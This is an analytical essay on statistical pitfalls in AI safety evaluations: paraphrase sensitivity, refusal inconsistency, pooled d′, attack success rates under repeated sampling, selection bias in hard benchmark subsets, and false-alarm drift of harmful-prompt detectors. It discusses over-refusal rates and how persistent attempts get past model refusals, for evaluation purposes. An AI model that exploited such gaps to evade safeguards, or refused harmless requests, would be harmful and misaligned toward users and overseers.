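One experiment used both paraphrases and repeated runs of a published test of whether a model will take part in insider trading when under pressure. Researchers generated 200 paraphrases of the prompt: 50 much shorter, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. They ran the original and every paraphrase 100 times on each model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. Llama 3.3 took part in more than 85% of runs on the original prompt, but in only 1% of runs on shorter versions. Qwen 3 took part in 0% of runs on the much shorter versions and about 30% on the slightly shorter ones.

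At a rate of 85%, the standard error for 100 runs is 3.6 percentage points, so noise can't explain these gaps. The researchers suspect that the published prompt entered the training data of newer models and made them more vulnerable to its wording. That is possible, but paraphrases of about the same length as the original also had higher rates. In Llama 2, an older model, the rate rose with length and the original didn't stand out. Much shorter versions may leave out some of the pressure that makes the scenario effective.

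Showing that publication matters would require comparing the original's rate with the spread of rates among equally long and detailed paraphrases, for several published and unpublished scenarios. Whatever the cause, anyone who ran only the original on Llama 3.3 would get a precise rate that is far from the rates for shorter versions of the same scenario.

### Refusals with accepted neighbours

In *When Safety Blocks Sense*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) looked for similar inconsistencies in how models treat harmless prompts. They sampled 2,000 prompts from three collections, including OR-Bench, and generated five paraphrases of each. They kept paraphrases that were close enough to the original in meaning (a similarity of at least 0.60, measured by a small language model), didn't share too many characters with it, and received a middling combined safety score (0.30 to 0.70) from three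 moderation tools. This produced a set of 10,724 prompts.

Each model answered every prompt once at temperature zero, and phrases such as "can't" or "sorry" marked an answer as a refusal. For each refused prompt, Anonto and colleagues then found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They gave each pair of refused and accepted prompts a confusion score, a weighted sum of three differences:

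- how far apart the words of the two prompts are in the model's internal representation (weight 0.4)
- how much the probabilities that the model assigns to those words differ (0.1)
- how much the two prompts differ in perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model (0.5)

A refused prompt's confusion index is the average over its five pairs, and a model's confusion rate is the share of its refusals with an index of at least 0.75.

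| Model | False-alarm rate | Average confusion index | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.81% | 0.715 | 20.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.7% |

Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, but Mistral's confusion rate is 40.9% and Qwen's is 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen's refusals are much more consistent, a difference that the false-alarm rate alone does not measure.

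The models are more alike than their rates make them look. Their average indices differ by only 0.067, and within each model the index has a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04. The threshold of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average and more than two standard deviations above Qwen's, so a modest difference in the average index produces a hundredfold difference in the rate. With a threshold of 0.60, both rates would probably be close to 100%.

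It is also unclear how well the index measures inconsistency. The five neighbours can come from anywhere in the set, including paraphrases of other prompts, and they need not reach any minimum similarity. The score rises when a refused prompt and its accepted neighbour differ more in wording or perplexity, so a refused prompt with no close accepted paraphrase could get a high score. Anonto and colleagues also tested two classifiers. One rejected 97% of the prompts, leaving only 303 accepted prompts to serve as neighbours, and the other rejected 2.4%, but their average indices were almost the same, at 0.737 and 0.742. Because the score depends on each model's representations and probabilities, it may also differ between models for reasons unrelated to refusal. Calculating it for pairs of accepted prompts would show how much of the difference remains when there is no inconsistency.

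Anonto and colleagues also report that Mistral 7B's refusals are more confused for low-risk paraphrases than for high-risk ones, which are near risky wording. The confusion rate is 59.4% for low-risk prompts that share both meaning and much of their wording with the original, and 27.8% for high-risk prompts that share meaning but little wording. But low-risk prompts that share little wording have a rate of 27.3%, so shared wording seems to matter more than risk. The evidence is also thin, because the published group sizes and refusal rates imply that the three percentages are 19 of 32, 5 of 18 and 3 of 11 refusals.

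A simpler measure uses only the verdicts within each family of paraphrases. If a model refuses a share p of all prompts, two prompts picked at random get different verdicts with a probability of 2p(1 − p), which is 9.5% when p is 5%. Let D be the probability that two paraphrases from the same family get different verdicts. Then

ρ = 1 − D ÷ [2p(1 − p)]

is the intraclass correlation. It is 1 if the model always treats a whole family alike, and 0 if paraphrases of one request agree no more often than unrelated prompts. Unlike the confusion index, it requires the families to be real, in the sense that every member asks for the same thing. A similarity of 0.60 is a fairly loose guarantee of that.

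### Why pooling changes d′

Averaging the item rates for many prompts gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The d′ calculated from these average rates differs from the average d′, because d′ is not a linear function of the rates. In this example, a classifier has the same sensitivity on two topics but flags prompts on one of them much more readily. Each topic supplies half the harmful prompts and half the harmless ones.

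| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 50.0% | 2.3% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Weapons | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Pooled | 73.9% | 26.1% | 1.28 | 0.00 |

The pooled d′ is more than a third too low for either topic, and a larger test would give the same answer. Psychologists face the same problem when they average over people or words, and have studied it for decades. Macmillan and Kaplan (1985) analysed sensitivity estimates calculated from average hit and false-alarm rates. Rouder and Lu (2005), in *An introduction to Bayesian hierarchical models*, showed that ignoring differences between participants and items makes estimates of sensitivity too low, however much data one collects. Pratte and Rouder (2011) point out that averaging would be justified only if people and items didn't differ, and that in memory experiments both differ substantially.

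Morey, Pratte and Rouder (2008), in *Problematic effects of aggregation in zROC analysis and a hierarchical modeling solution*, worked through two cases. In the first, every item has a d′ of 2, but half have a criterion 2 units lower, as in the table. They fitted a line to the whole z-ROC instead of using one point, and got a d′ of 1.43. In the second, all items have the same criterion, but half have a d′ of 3 and half a d′ of 1. The fitted line gives a d′ of 2.03, close to the true average, but its slope is 0.72 instead of 1. Anyone looking at the pooled data would infer that signal scores are 1.39 times as spread out as noise scores, although the two spreads are equal for each item. A mixture of easy and hard harmful topics could produce the same pattern in a safety classifier.

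Whether that inference is wrong depends on the question. Morey and colleagues wanted to isolate a process in memory from differences between words. An operator who uses one threshold for all traffic gets the pooled rates, and the harmful prompts in that traffic do vary widely in score, so a d′ of 1.28 fairly describes the system's performance for that operator. The d′ of 2 on each topic shows what separate thresholds could achieve. With each threshold at its midpoint, the hit rate would be 84.1% and the false-alarm rate 15.9% on both topics, compared with 73.9% and 26.1% now.

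Pooling can also make d′ too high. If all the harmful prompts were about weapons and all the harmless ones about chemistry, the rates would be 97.7% and 2.3%, and d′ would be 4. With the topics swapped, both rates would be 50% and d′ would be 0. With a milder imbalance, where three quarters of the harmful prompts and one quarter of the harmless ones were about weapons, d′ would be 2.14, or 0.61 with those shares reversed. Such imbalances are common because the harmful and harmless prompts in a test set often come from different sources, as most of Gupta and Tanwisuth's harmful requests did.

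One remedy is to calculate d′ for each topic and average the results. *Calculating Estimates of Sensitivity from Group Data* (Hautus, 1997) compared averaging with pooling to find when each is less biased. Topics tend to be small, however, and small samples often produce rates of 0% or 100%, which must be corrected before d′ can be calculated. In simulations for Hautus's *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, the log-linear correction always led to an underestimate of d′. With ten harmful and ten harmless prompts on each topic in the table, the corrected d′ would average about 1.56, which is better than 1.28 but still well short of 2.

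### A model with effects for prompts and classifiers

A regression model can use every verdict without pooling the topics or correcting each one separately. Samara (2026), in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*, describes such a model for speed dating, where each person judges whether several partners are interested and several people judge each partner. A response matrix has the same crossed structure, with classifiers as the judges and prompts as the partners. Let h be 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. Then

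P(classifier i flags prompt j) = Φ(α + βh + uᵢ + wᵢh + vⱼ)

where Φ is the normal curve's cumulative area, as before. For an average classifier and an average prompt, z(false-alarm rate) is α and z(hit rate) is α + β. It follows that d′ = β and c = −(α + β/2), as Samara shows. The other terms are random effects, which means that the model treats them as draws from normal distributions with a mean of zero and estimates the variance of each distribution.

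| Term | What its variance measures |
|---|---|
| uᵢ | how much classifiers differ in their readiness to flag harmless prompts |
| wᵢ | how much classifiers differ in d′ |
| vⱼ | how much prompts of the same class differ in how readily classifiers flag them |

The normal curve adds a variance of 1, which represents everything the other terms leave out. An analyst can add a term for how a particular classifier reacts to a particular prompt only if each cell has several runs, because one run is not enough to separate that reaction from random noise.

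The model also gives a formula for the bias from pooling. If the prompts' effects have a variance of σ², averaging over prompts turns a d′ of β into

pooled d′ = β ÷ √(1 + σ²)

When d′ is 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 between prompts lowers the pooled d′ to 1.79, and a standard deviation of 1 lowers it to 1.41. The two-topic example also has a standard deviation of 1, but its pooled d′ is 1.28 because its prompts fall into two groups instead of following a normal distribution.

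In this version, vⱼ has the same variance for harmful and harmless prompts. Morey and colleagues instead give each word two effects, one for when a participant has studied it and one for when they haven't, which works because some participants study a given word and others don't. A safety test can use matched pairs of prompts in place of words, with one effect for the harmful prompt in each pair and one for the harmless prompt. A positive correlation between the two effects across pairs means that some topics or verbs tend to be flagged regardless of intent, while a negative correlation means that some pairs are easier to tell apart than others.

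Morey and colleagues checked that their version of the model recovers the true d′. They set d′ to 2 and simulated 200 experiments, each with 50 participants giving confidence ratings for 100 items. The median estimate was 2.02, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.22, and about 95% of the intervals contained the true value.

Random effects also help when a topic or classifier has few verdicts. They pull its estimate towards the average of the others, so a count of zero false alarms no longer produces an infinite z. The tutorial *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) lists this among the advantages of regression. Another advantage is that regression measures the uncertainty of its results, whereas calculating d′ for each person and then averaging the values ignores how uncertain each one is.

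Comparing two versions of a safeguard requires a term γ for the new version and a term δ for the new version on harmful prompts. The change in d′ is then δ, and the change in c is −γ − δ/2. Samara fitted the equivalent model to simulated speed-dating data in which two groups had the same sensitivity but different criteria. The estimated difference in c was 0.30 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.64), and the interval for the difference in d′ was wider, from −0.80 to 0.49. A safety team with a d′ interval like that couldn't rule out a large loss of sensitivity in the new version.

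The number of classifiers often limits an analysis more than the number of prompts. Results from four classifiers give hardly any information about how much classifiers vary in general. It then makes more sense to estimate a separate effect for each of the four and draw no conclusions about other classifiers, while still treating the prompts as random.

### Prompts as a sample or as the whole target

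The case for treating prompts as random draws goes back to the psychologist Herbert Clark, who in 1973 criticised a common practice in language research. Experimenters would use a few dozen words to test, say, whether people read one kind of word faster than another. Their statistics allowed for the chance that other participants would give different results, but not that other words would. The experimenters therefore drew conclusions about the language from results that applied only to the words they had tested.

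The same mistake is easy to make with prompts. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a classifier catches fewer requests in slang than in formal English. They write 20 prompts of each kind and run each prompt 100 times. As before, the true rates within each kind have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a mean near 0.5. The observed hit rates differ by 10 percentage points. If the researcher treats only the runs as random, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, and the evidence for a real difference looks overwhelming. If they also treat the prompts as a sample, the standard error is 6.5 points, and the difference could easily be due to which prompts they wrote.

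If slang made no difference in general, an analysis that ignored variation between prompts would still find a significant effect about two times in three. Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues found a similar problem in research on how well people judge their own memory. When items had random effects, mixed models did better than the usual analysis by participant, which produced far too many false positives with every measure of accuracy the researchers used.

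One reasonable reply to Clark's argument is that the benchmark itself is sometimes the target. A company may have a list of requests that its chatbot must always refuse, and want to know only whether a new version refuses them. The list then isn't a sample of anything. Nor do the prompts in XSTest need to be treated as a sample to claim that one model scored higher than another on it, unless the claim is meant to cover harmless questions in general. Handwritten prompts also aren't random draws from a population, so using a random-effects model requires assuming that the next researcher's prompts would vary in roughly the same way.

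The two views give different standard errors for the same data. Suppose there are 100 prompts with 10 runs each, again with a standard deviation of 0.2 between prompts. The standard error of the overall rate is 1.4 percentage points for those 100 prompts and 2.5 points for the population they represent. More runs of the same prompts would bring the first error towards zero, but the second could never fall below 2 points. Using the same 1,000 runs on 1,000 different prompts would reduce the second error to 1.6 points. For a claim about a population, new prompts are therefore usually more useful than reruns.

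Comparisons on the same prompts are less sensitive to this choice. Suppose one version of a model refuses 160 of 200 harmful prompts and the next refuses 170, because it refuses 15 that the old version answered and answers 5 that the old version refused. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a standard error of 3.8 points for the 5-point gain. Using the difference on each prompt reduces the standard error to 2.2 points, because prompts that both versions refuse or both answer add nothing to the uncertainty. The new version's gains may still be specific to these prompts.

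### Standard errors for families of prompts

The usual formula for a standard error assumes that prompts are independent, but paraphrases of one request are not. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others too, so 20 paraphrases carry much less information than 20 unrelated requests. Clustered standard errors account for this correlation. Economists and other social scientists have long used them, and in 2024 Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommended them for language-model tests in which questions come in related groups.

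The calculation takes three steps. Subtract the overall rate from each verdict, add up the results within each family, and then combine the family totals:

clustered standard error = (1/N) × √(sum of the squared family totals)

where N is the total number of prompts. If verdicts within a family tend to agree, the deviations in a family have the same sign and the totals are large. If the verdicts are unrelated, the deviations partly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

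For families of equal size m, clustering multiplies the ordinary standard error by about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the intraclass correlation. Xie and colleagues' 440 requests, each with 20 rewordings, make 9,240 prompts in families of 21. At a refusal rate of 50%, the ordinary standard error is 0.5 percentage points. The correct figure is 1.7 points if ρ is 0.5 and 2.4 points if ρ is 1, the same as for the 440 original requests alone. The 8,800 rewordings therefore add no precision if wording doesn't affect whether the model refuses. They add more when wording does matter, and are then also worth having for their own sake.

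Families of prompts aren't always labelled. In OR-Bench, many harmless prompts share a harmful original with others, and an analyst needs to know which ones belong together. How to group prompts also depends on the claim. Grouping SORRY-Bench by request is enough for a claim about other requests on the same 44 topics. A claim about new topics requires grouping by topic, which leaves 44 clusters instead of 440 and usually gives a larger standard error. With very few clusters, such as XSTest's ten prompt types, the standard error formula becomes unreliable.

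Clustering corrects the standard error of a rate but leaves the rate unchanged, so it can't remove the bias in a pooled d′. A mixed model can handle both problems if it includes random effects for both family and wording. The variance between wordings then measures how much a verdict depends on phrasing, and the variance between families measures how much it depends on the request.

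## How the choice of harmful prompts changes the hit rate

Suppose a classifier flags 95% of plainly worded harmful requests, 40% of indirect ones and 1% of harmless prompts. Its overall hit rate and d′ then depend on what share of the harmful requests in the test set are indirect.

| Plain / indirect requests | Hit rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 95% | 3.97 | 0.34 |
| 80 / 20 | 84% | 3.32 | 0.67 |
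| 50 / 50 | 67.5% | 2.78 | 0.94 |
| 20 / 80 | 51% | 2.35 | 1.15 |
| 0 / 100 | 40% | 2.07 | 1.29 |

The classifier and its threshold are the same in every row. But someone who saw a hit rate of 84% in one report and 51% in the next might conclude that the classifier had become worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones (d′ fell by almost 1) and less ready to flag anything (c rose by 0.48).

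The overall hit rate is a weighted average of the hit rates on each kind of harmful prompt, just as the overall false alarm rate is a weighted average of the rates on ordinary and borderline prompts. Harmful prompts can also be grouped by topic, language or family of attack.

The mix can also change which of two classifiers has the higher hit rate. A second classifier that flags 75% of both plain and indirect requests scores lower than the first on an 80/20 set and higher on a 20/80 set. The two score the same when 64% of the requests are plain. If one classifier is better on both kinds of request, the order can reverse only when the two are tested on different mixes. For example, a classifier that flags 90% of plain requests and 30% of indirect ones is worse than the first on both kinds, but it would score 78% on an 80/20 set, while the first scores 51% on a 20/80 set.

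### What an attack success rate estimates

Many safety papers report an attack success rate instead of a hit rate. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which an attacker got the answer they wanted. It equals one minus the hit rate if the attacker tries each prompt once and every answer is either a refusal or harmful.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate for a wider group of patients. Three things define that probability:

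- the success criteria, which determine what answers count as harmful
- a distribution over harmful goals, which is the target population of harmful requests
- the conditions of the test, such as the system's settings and what the attacker knows and may do

An actual test uses a judge to approximate the true criteria and a list of prompts to approximate the distribution.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. We learn little about which drug works better by comparing two-year survival with a new drug to three-year survival with an old one, however many patients took part. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate must accurately estimate its underlying probability.

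The 84% and 51% in the table could fail either requirement. If one team protects a product whose abusers ask plainly and the other protects a product whose abusers are more guarded, both figures may be accurate, but they measure hit rates for different populations. If both teams wanted the rate for the same population, at least one used the wrong mix of prompts.

Comparisons between topics have the same problem. A model may have a hit rate of 90% on fraud and 70% on hate speech because it handles hate speech worse, or because whoever wrote the hate-speech prompts made them subtler. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that test builders rarely try to make prompts equally difficult across topics. The comparison makes sense if the prompts on each topic come from real traffic, because the two rates then describe how often the system catches the fraud and hate-speech requests it actually receives.

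Testing two versions of a model on the same list of prompts doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If the developer trained the newer version on those prompts, its hit rate on them no longer indicates how it handles other harmful requests.

### One attempt or the best of many

An attack's measured success rate depends partly on the number of attempts at each prompt. In one published comparison, one attack method had a success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model and another had 31%. The researchers generated 392 responses to each prompt for the first method and scored the most promising one, but generated only one response per prompt for the second. A prompt that yields a harmful answer only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 392 tries, so the gap may be very weak evidence that the first method is better.

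Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 chat models on 100 harmful prompts to measure the effect of repeated attempts. They collected 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 combinations of temperature and similar settings. The success rate of a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful response in 49 rose steadily with temperature.

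The explanation lies in the item rates. At higher temperatures, the success rate fell for many prompts, while more of the prompts that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally. The average barely moved. But if a prompt succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

which rises very quickly as p moves away from zero.

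In two invented cases, the same 100 prompts have an average success rate of 20%. In the "settled" case, 20 prompts always succeed and the other 80 never do. In the "spread" case, those 20 succeed 80% of the time and the other 80 succeed 5% of the time.

| Attempts per prompt | Settled | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 20% | 47% |
| 49 | 20% | 94% |

Both systems have a single-attempt hit rate of 80%. If a user tries each prompt 49 times, the first system still withholds help on 80 of the 100 prompts, but the second does so on only 6. An evaluator can't see this difference in any summary of single attempts, so one who cares about persistent users needs the hit rate for each prompt.

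Counting single attempts suits a question about how often a system will produce something harmful in ordinary use, while counting the best of many attempts suits a question about determined misuse. A comparison needs the same number of attempts on both sides, so an attack tested with 50 attempts should be compared with 50 attempts at the plain request. On another set, of 160 prompts, an earlier study reported a success rate of 31% for a Llama 2 model with one response to each unmodified prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% when they counted the best of 50 responses at a high temperature. The two studies used different judges, which may account for some of the difference.

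### Harmful prompts that are not harmful

Even 31% is a surprisingly high failure rate for unmodified requests to a cautious model. On the same 160 prompts, other models had rates of up to 52%, and some categories, such as adult content, had rates of 80% to 94%. The prompts are a large part of the reason. One in the adult category asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which no reasonable reading of a usage policy forbids.

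Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one prompt would clearly break the policy, and answering two others clearly would not. The remaining seven were borderline, often because they ask whether the model can do something instead of asking it to do it.

If a share m of the "harmful" set is in fact harmless, the measured hit rate is

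measured hit rate = (1 − m) × true hit rate + m × false-alarm rate

If 10% of the prompts labelled harmful are actually harmless, a classifier with a true hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% will have a measured hit rate of only 85.6%, and its measured d′ will fall from 3.97 to 3.39. Even if it caught every harmful prompt, its measured hit rate could not exceed 90.1% unless it also flagged more harmless ones. Training a classifier to score well on such a set therefore partly trains it to raise false alarms.

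Errors by the judge can distort a comparison in a similar way. Suppose two systems both give harmful answers to half the prompts, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. For one system, the judge labels 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones as harmful, while for the other it labels 76% and 16% as harmful. The measured success rates are then 60% and 46%, although the systems are equally safe. In practice, researchers have found that judges often mistake one style of safe answer by Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack.

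### Requests that the model would have refused anyway

A classifier placed in front of a chatbot adds protection only on harmful requests that the chatbot would otherwise answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested several such classifiers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Each caught a larger share of the harmful requests the chatbot refuses than of those it answers, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The hit rate on all harmful requests can therefore be much higher than the hit rate on those the chatbot would answer.

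In an invented example, a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and answers the other 100. A classifier flags 90% of the refused requests and 45% of the answered ones, so its overall hit rate is 85.5%. If the classifier's misses were unrelated to the model's, about 14 or 15 requests would get past both, but in this example 55 do.

Which requests count as answered depends on the model and on how many times the researcher asks. Karne collected eight responses to each of 647 requests and counted a request as answered if at least one response complied. With identical wording, Gemma 4 31B answered 340 of the requests and Qwen3-32B answered 482. The four text classifiers gave the same verdicts in both analyses, but the ratios ranged from 1.1 to 6.4 for Gemma and from 1.0 to 3.4 for Qwen.

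The number of responses sampled per request matters just as much. A request that the model answers 5% of the time has a 5% chance of counting as answered after one response, 34% after eight and 99% after 100. As the number of responses grows, the answered group includes more requests that the model nearly always refuses, and the classifier's hit rate on that group approaches its overall hit rate.

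Weighting the requests avoids the arbitrary cut-off. Let aⱼ be the share of responses in which the model answers request j, and let fⱼ be 1 if the classifier flags that request and 0 if it doesn't. Then

hit rate on answered requests = (a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …) ÷ (a₁ + a₂ + …)

If users try a prompt K times, 1 − (1 − aⱼ)ᴷ replaces aⱼ. The resulting rate still depends on the model. A company that runs one chatbot wants the rate for its own model, and has to measure it again whenever it changes the model. A developer who supplies the classifier to many companies can't give them all a single figure, because their models may differ.

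### Prompts chosen because earlier systems failed

Test builders often keep the prompts that earlier systems failed on, because nearly every current system passes the rest. The same statistics apply whether the failures are missed harmful prompts or false alarms.

Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of refusing each of 1,000 harmless prompts. One run produces about 100 refusals, and a researcher saves those prompts as a "hard" set. On a second run, the same chatbot will refuse only about 10 of the 100, because those prompts were no harder than the other 900 and were refused by chance. This is called regression to the mean.

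If the prompts do differ, some of the difficulty is real. A prompt's chance of entering the hard set is proportional to its refusal rate, so the expected refusal rate on a second run is the average squared rate divided by the average rate, or

m + v ÷ m

where m is the mean of the true rates in the original set and v is their variance. With a mean of 10%, this gives

| Standard deviation of true rates | Expected refusal rate of the "hard" set on a second run |
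|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 100% |

In the last row, the chatbot always refuses 100 of the prompts and never refuses the other 900.

With harmful prompts, the same effect can make a useless fix look effective. Suppose a chatbot refuses each of 1,000 harmful prompts 90% of the time, and its developer collects the roughly 100 it answered. The developer changes the system prompt, retests those 100 and finds that the chatbot now refuses 90 of them, but it would have refused about 90 without the change. Retesting the old version on the same prompts would show that the change made no difference.

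Retesting a classifier only on the prompts it previously missed is biased toward showing improvement, even if the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text. Almost any change to the classifier will move some borderline prompts above the threshold and others below it. The hit rate on the old misses starts at zero and can't fall, while new misses appear among prompts that the developer didn't retest.

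### Who chose OR-Bench's hard prompts

OR-Bench's hard subset contains only prompts that at least three large models refused. The models used to select these prompts included GPT-3.5 Turbo (the 0125 version), Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen 1.5 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Cui and colleagues then tested all six, among others, on the subset.

In a simple model, seven chatbots each refuse 10% of harmless prompts, independently of one another. Six of them form the selection panel, and a prompt enters the hard set if at least three of the six refuse it. About 1.6% of prompts qualify. If verdicts don't change between runs, each panel member refuses 51% of the hard set on average, while the seventh chatbot still refuses 10%. The panel members' refusal rate is about five times higher only because their refusals were used to select the prompts.

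Real chatbots tend to refuse similar prompts, so the refusal rate of a chatbot outside the panel will also rise. The size of the rise depends on how closely that chatbot's refusals resemble the panel's. Some of the changes in the OR-Bench results are very uneven.

| Model | Named as a selecting model | Refuses, full set | Refuses, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | yes | 9.0% | 91.0% |
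| Llama 2 70B | yes | 13.9% | 96.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | no | 14.9% | 91.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | no | 16.5% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | yes | 2.2% | 37.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0301) | no | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | no | 2.4% | 38.4% |
| Mistral Medium | no | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| Mistral Large | no | 1.4% | 9.7% |

The 0301 version of GPT-3.5 refuses almost four times as many prompts as Claude 3 Opus on the full set, but far fewer on the hard subset. Cui and colleagues scored the full set by searching for typical refusal phrases and the hard subset with GPT-4. When they applied both methods to a sample of these two models' answers, the results differed by at most half a percentage point, so the difference in scoring can't explain the reversal.

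The clearest sign of a panel effect, where the choice of selecting models influences the results, is in the Llama 2 data. Of the three model sizes, the 70B refuses least on the full set and most on the hard subset, and it is the only one named as a selecting model. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the way they built the subset may have caused this.

Panel membership only partly determines which models the hard subset puts at a disadvantage. If the six named models were the entire panel, their refusal rates on the subset would add up to at least 300%, since every prompt needs three refusals. They add up to 372%, of which Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro contribute 275 percentage points. The subset therefore consists largely of prompts that those three refuse, which puts them at a disadvantage, along with models outside the panel that refuse similar prompts, such as the smaller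 Llama 2 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo 0125 was also on the panel, but it refuses only 12.7% of the subset because its refusals rarely counted toward a prompt's selection.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of selection systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using language-understanding tests instead of safety tests. They used each of 18 models in turn to remove the easy questions from four datasets, then tested all 18 on the remaining questions. Selection by stronger models generally left questions that were harder for all the models. On one dataset, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after selection by the strongest model. But the ranking of the models changed depending on which model was used for selection, and a model did especially badly on questions it had helped to select.

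Human annotators had also disagreed on more of the remaining questions. Safety tests can have the same problem, since a chatbot may refuse a prompt labeled harmless because it is actually harmful. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of prompts were harmful before filtering, which they say is more than the real share, 1.8% of the prompts that pass their filter would be harmful. Llama 3 70B refuses 37.7% of the hard subset but 2.2% of the full set, so prompts that meet the hard criterion can make up at most about 6% of the full set. If half of the harmful 1.8% met that criterion, they would account for at least 15% of the hard subset, and refusing them would be correct. Cui and colleagues warn that the subset may contain harmful or debatable prompts, and that its refusal rates are "amplified" compared with normal use.

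Hard sets are useful because they can separate strong systems with relatively few prompts. Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large refuse 2.2% and 1.4% of the full set. In a random sample of 1,000 prompts, the standard error of that 0.8-point difference would be about 0.6 points, too large to tell the two apart. On the 1,000 hard prompts, the difference is 28 points, with a standard error of 1.8. Phang and colleagues also accept that tests every model passes are of little use, and they don't entirely reject choosing test items because models fail them.

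The gain in precision applies to a different quantity from the overall refusal rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 and Mistral Medium had no named role in the selection and refuse about equally often on the full set, yet their rates on the hard subset are 38.4% and 13.9%. They differ in how often they refuse the prompts that the panel refused. This difference helps show where a model refuses too much, but it doesn't show that one of them refuses more harmless prompts in general.

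Test builders can keep most of the benefit by choosing each model's prompts without using that model's own responses. For example, they could score Claude 3 Opus on the prompts that at least three of the other panel members refused, then do the same for each member. Every model would then be scored on a slightly different set, so they should also publish each model's refusal rate on a random sample of the full collection.

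## How the choice of harmless prompts changes false alarms, thresholds and AUROC

Researchers use harmless prompts to choose a classifier's threshold and then to measure its false-alarm rate. If the prompts for both steps come from the same source, the measured rate will be close to the intended one almost automatically, even if the classifier raises far more false alarms on the prompts that users send.

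### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

A calibrated threshold is a quantile of the scores on harmless prompts. With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% limit on false alarms, it is the eleventh-highest score. The score of a new harmless prompt from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking, and the classifier flags the prompt if its score is in the top eleven. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 11/201, or about 5.5%. This holds for any classifier and any distribution of scores, as long as ties are rare.

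The 5.5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With sets of 200, the true false-alarm rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points.

The argument fails if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts, because a new prompt is then not equally likely to take each place in the ranking. Suppose the calibration scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of users' harmless prompts have the same spread but a higher mean.

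| Mean score of users' harmless prompts | False alarms, threshold set for 5% | False alarms, threshold set for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 8.2% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 9.2% |

A shift of one standard deviation in harmless prompts' scores toward the threshold multiplies the false-alarm rate by five if the false-alarm limit is 5%, and by nine if it is 1%. The proportional increase is larger under stricter limits, which busy chatbots need.

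### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much the false alarm rates of real detectors change with the source of harmless prompts. They tested four detectors that use a language model's internal activity, and a simpler one based on perplexity, on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their main example, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. They set each threshold to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a set of instructions written by employees of the software company Databricks, then applied it to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat.

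MTK's false-alarm rate on ToxicChat was 11.6% with Llama 3, 23.6% with Llama 2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral. In the normal model above, these rates correspond to shifts of only 0.45 to 1.04 standard deviations.

Sampling error can't explain rates that high. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that, with 200 calibration prompts, chance alone would push a measured rate above about 9% only one time in twenty. They tested five detectors on four models, and the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations on both ToxicChat and WildChat. A few of these rates, such as 6.8% for the detector HiddenDetect with Llama 3, are within the range of chance, but most are too high for chance to explain.

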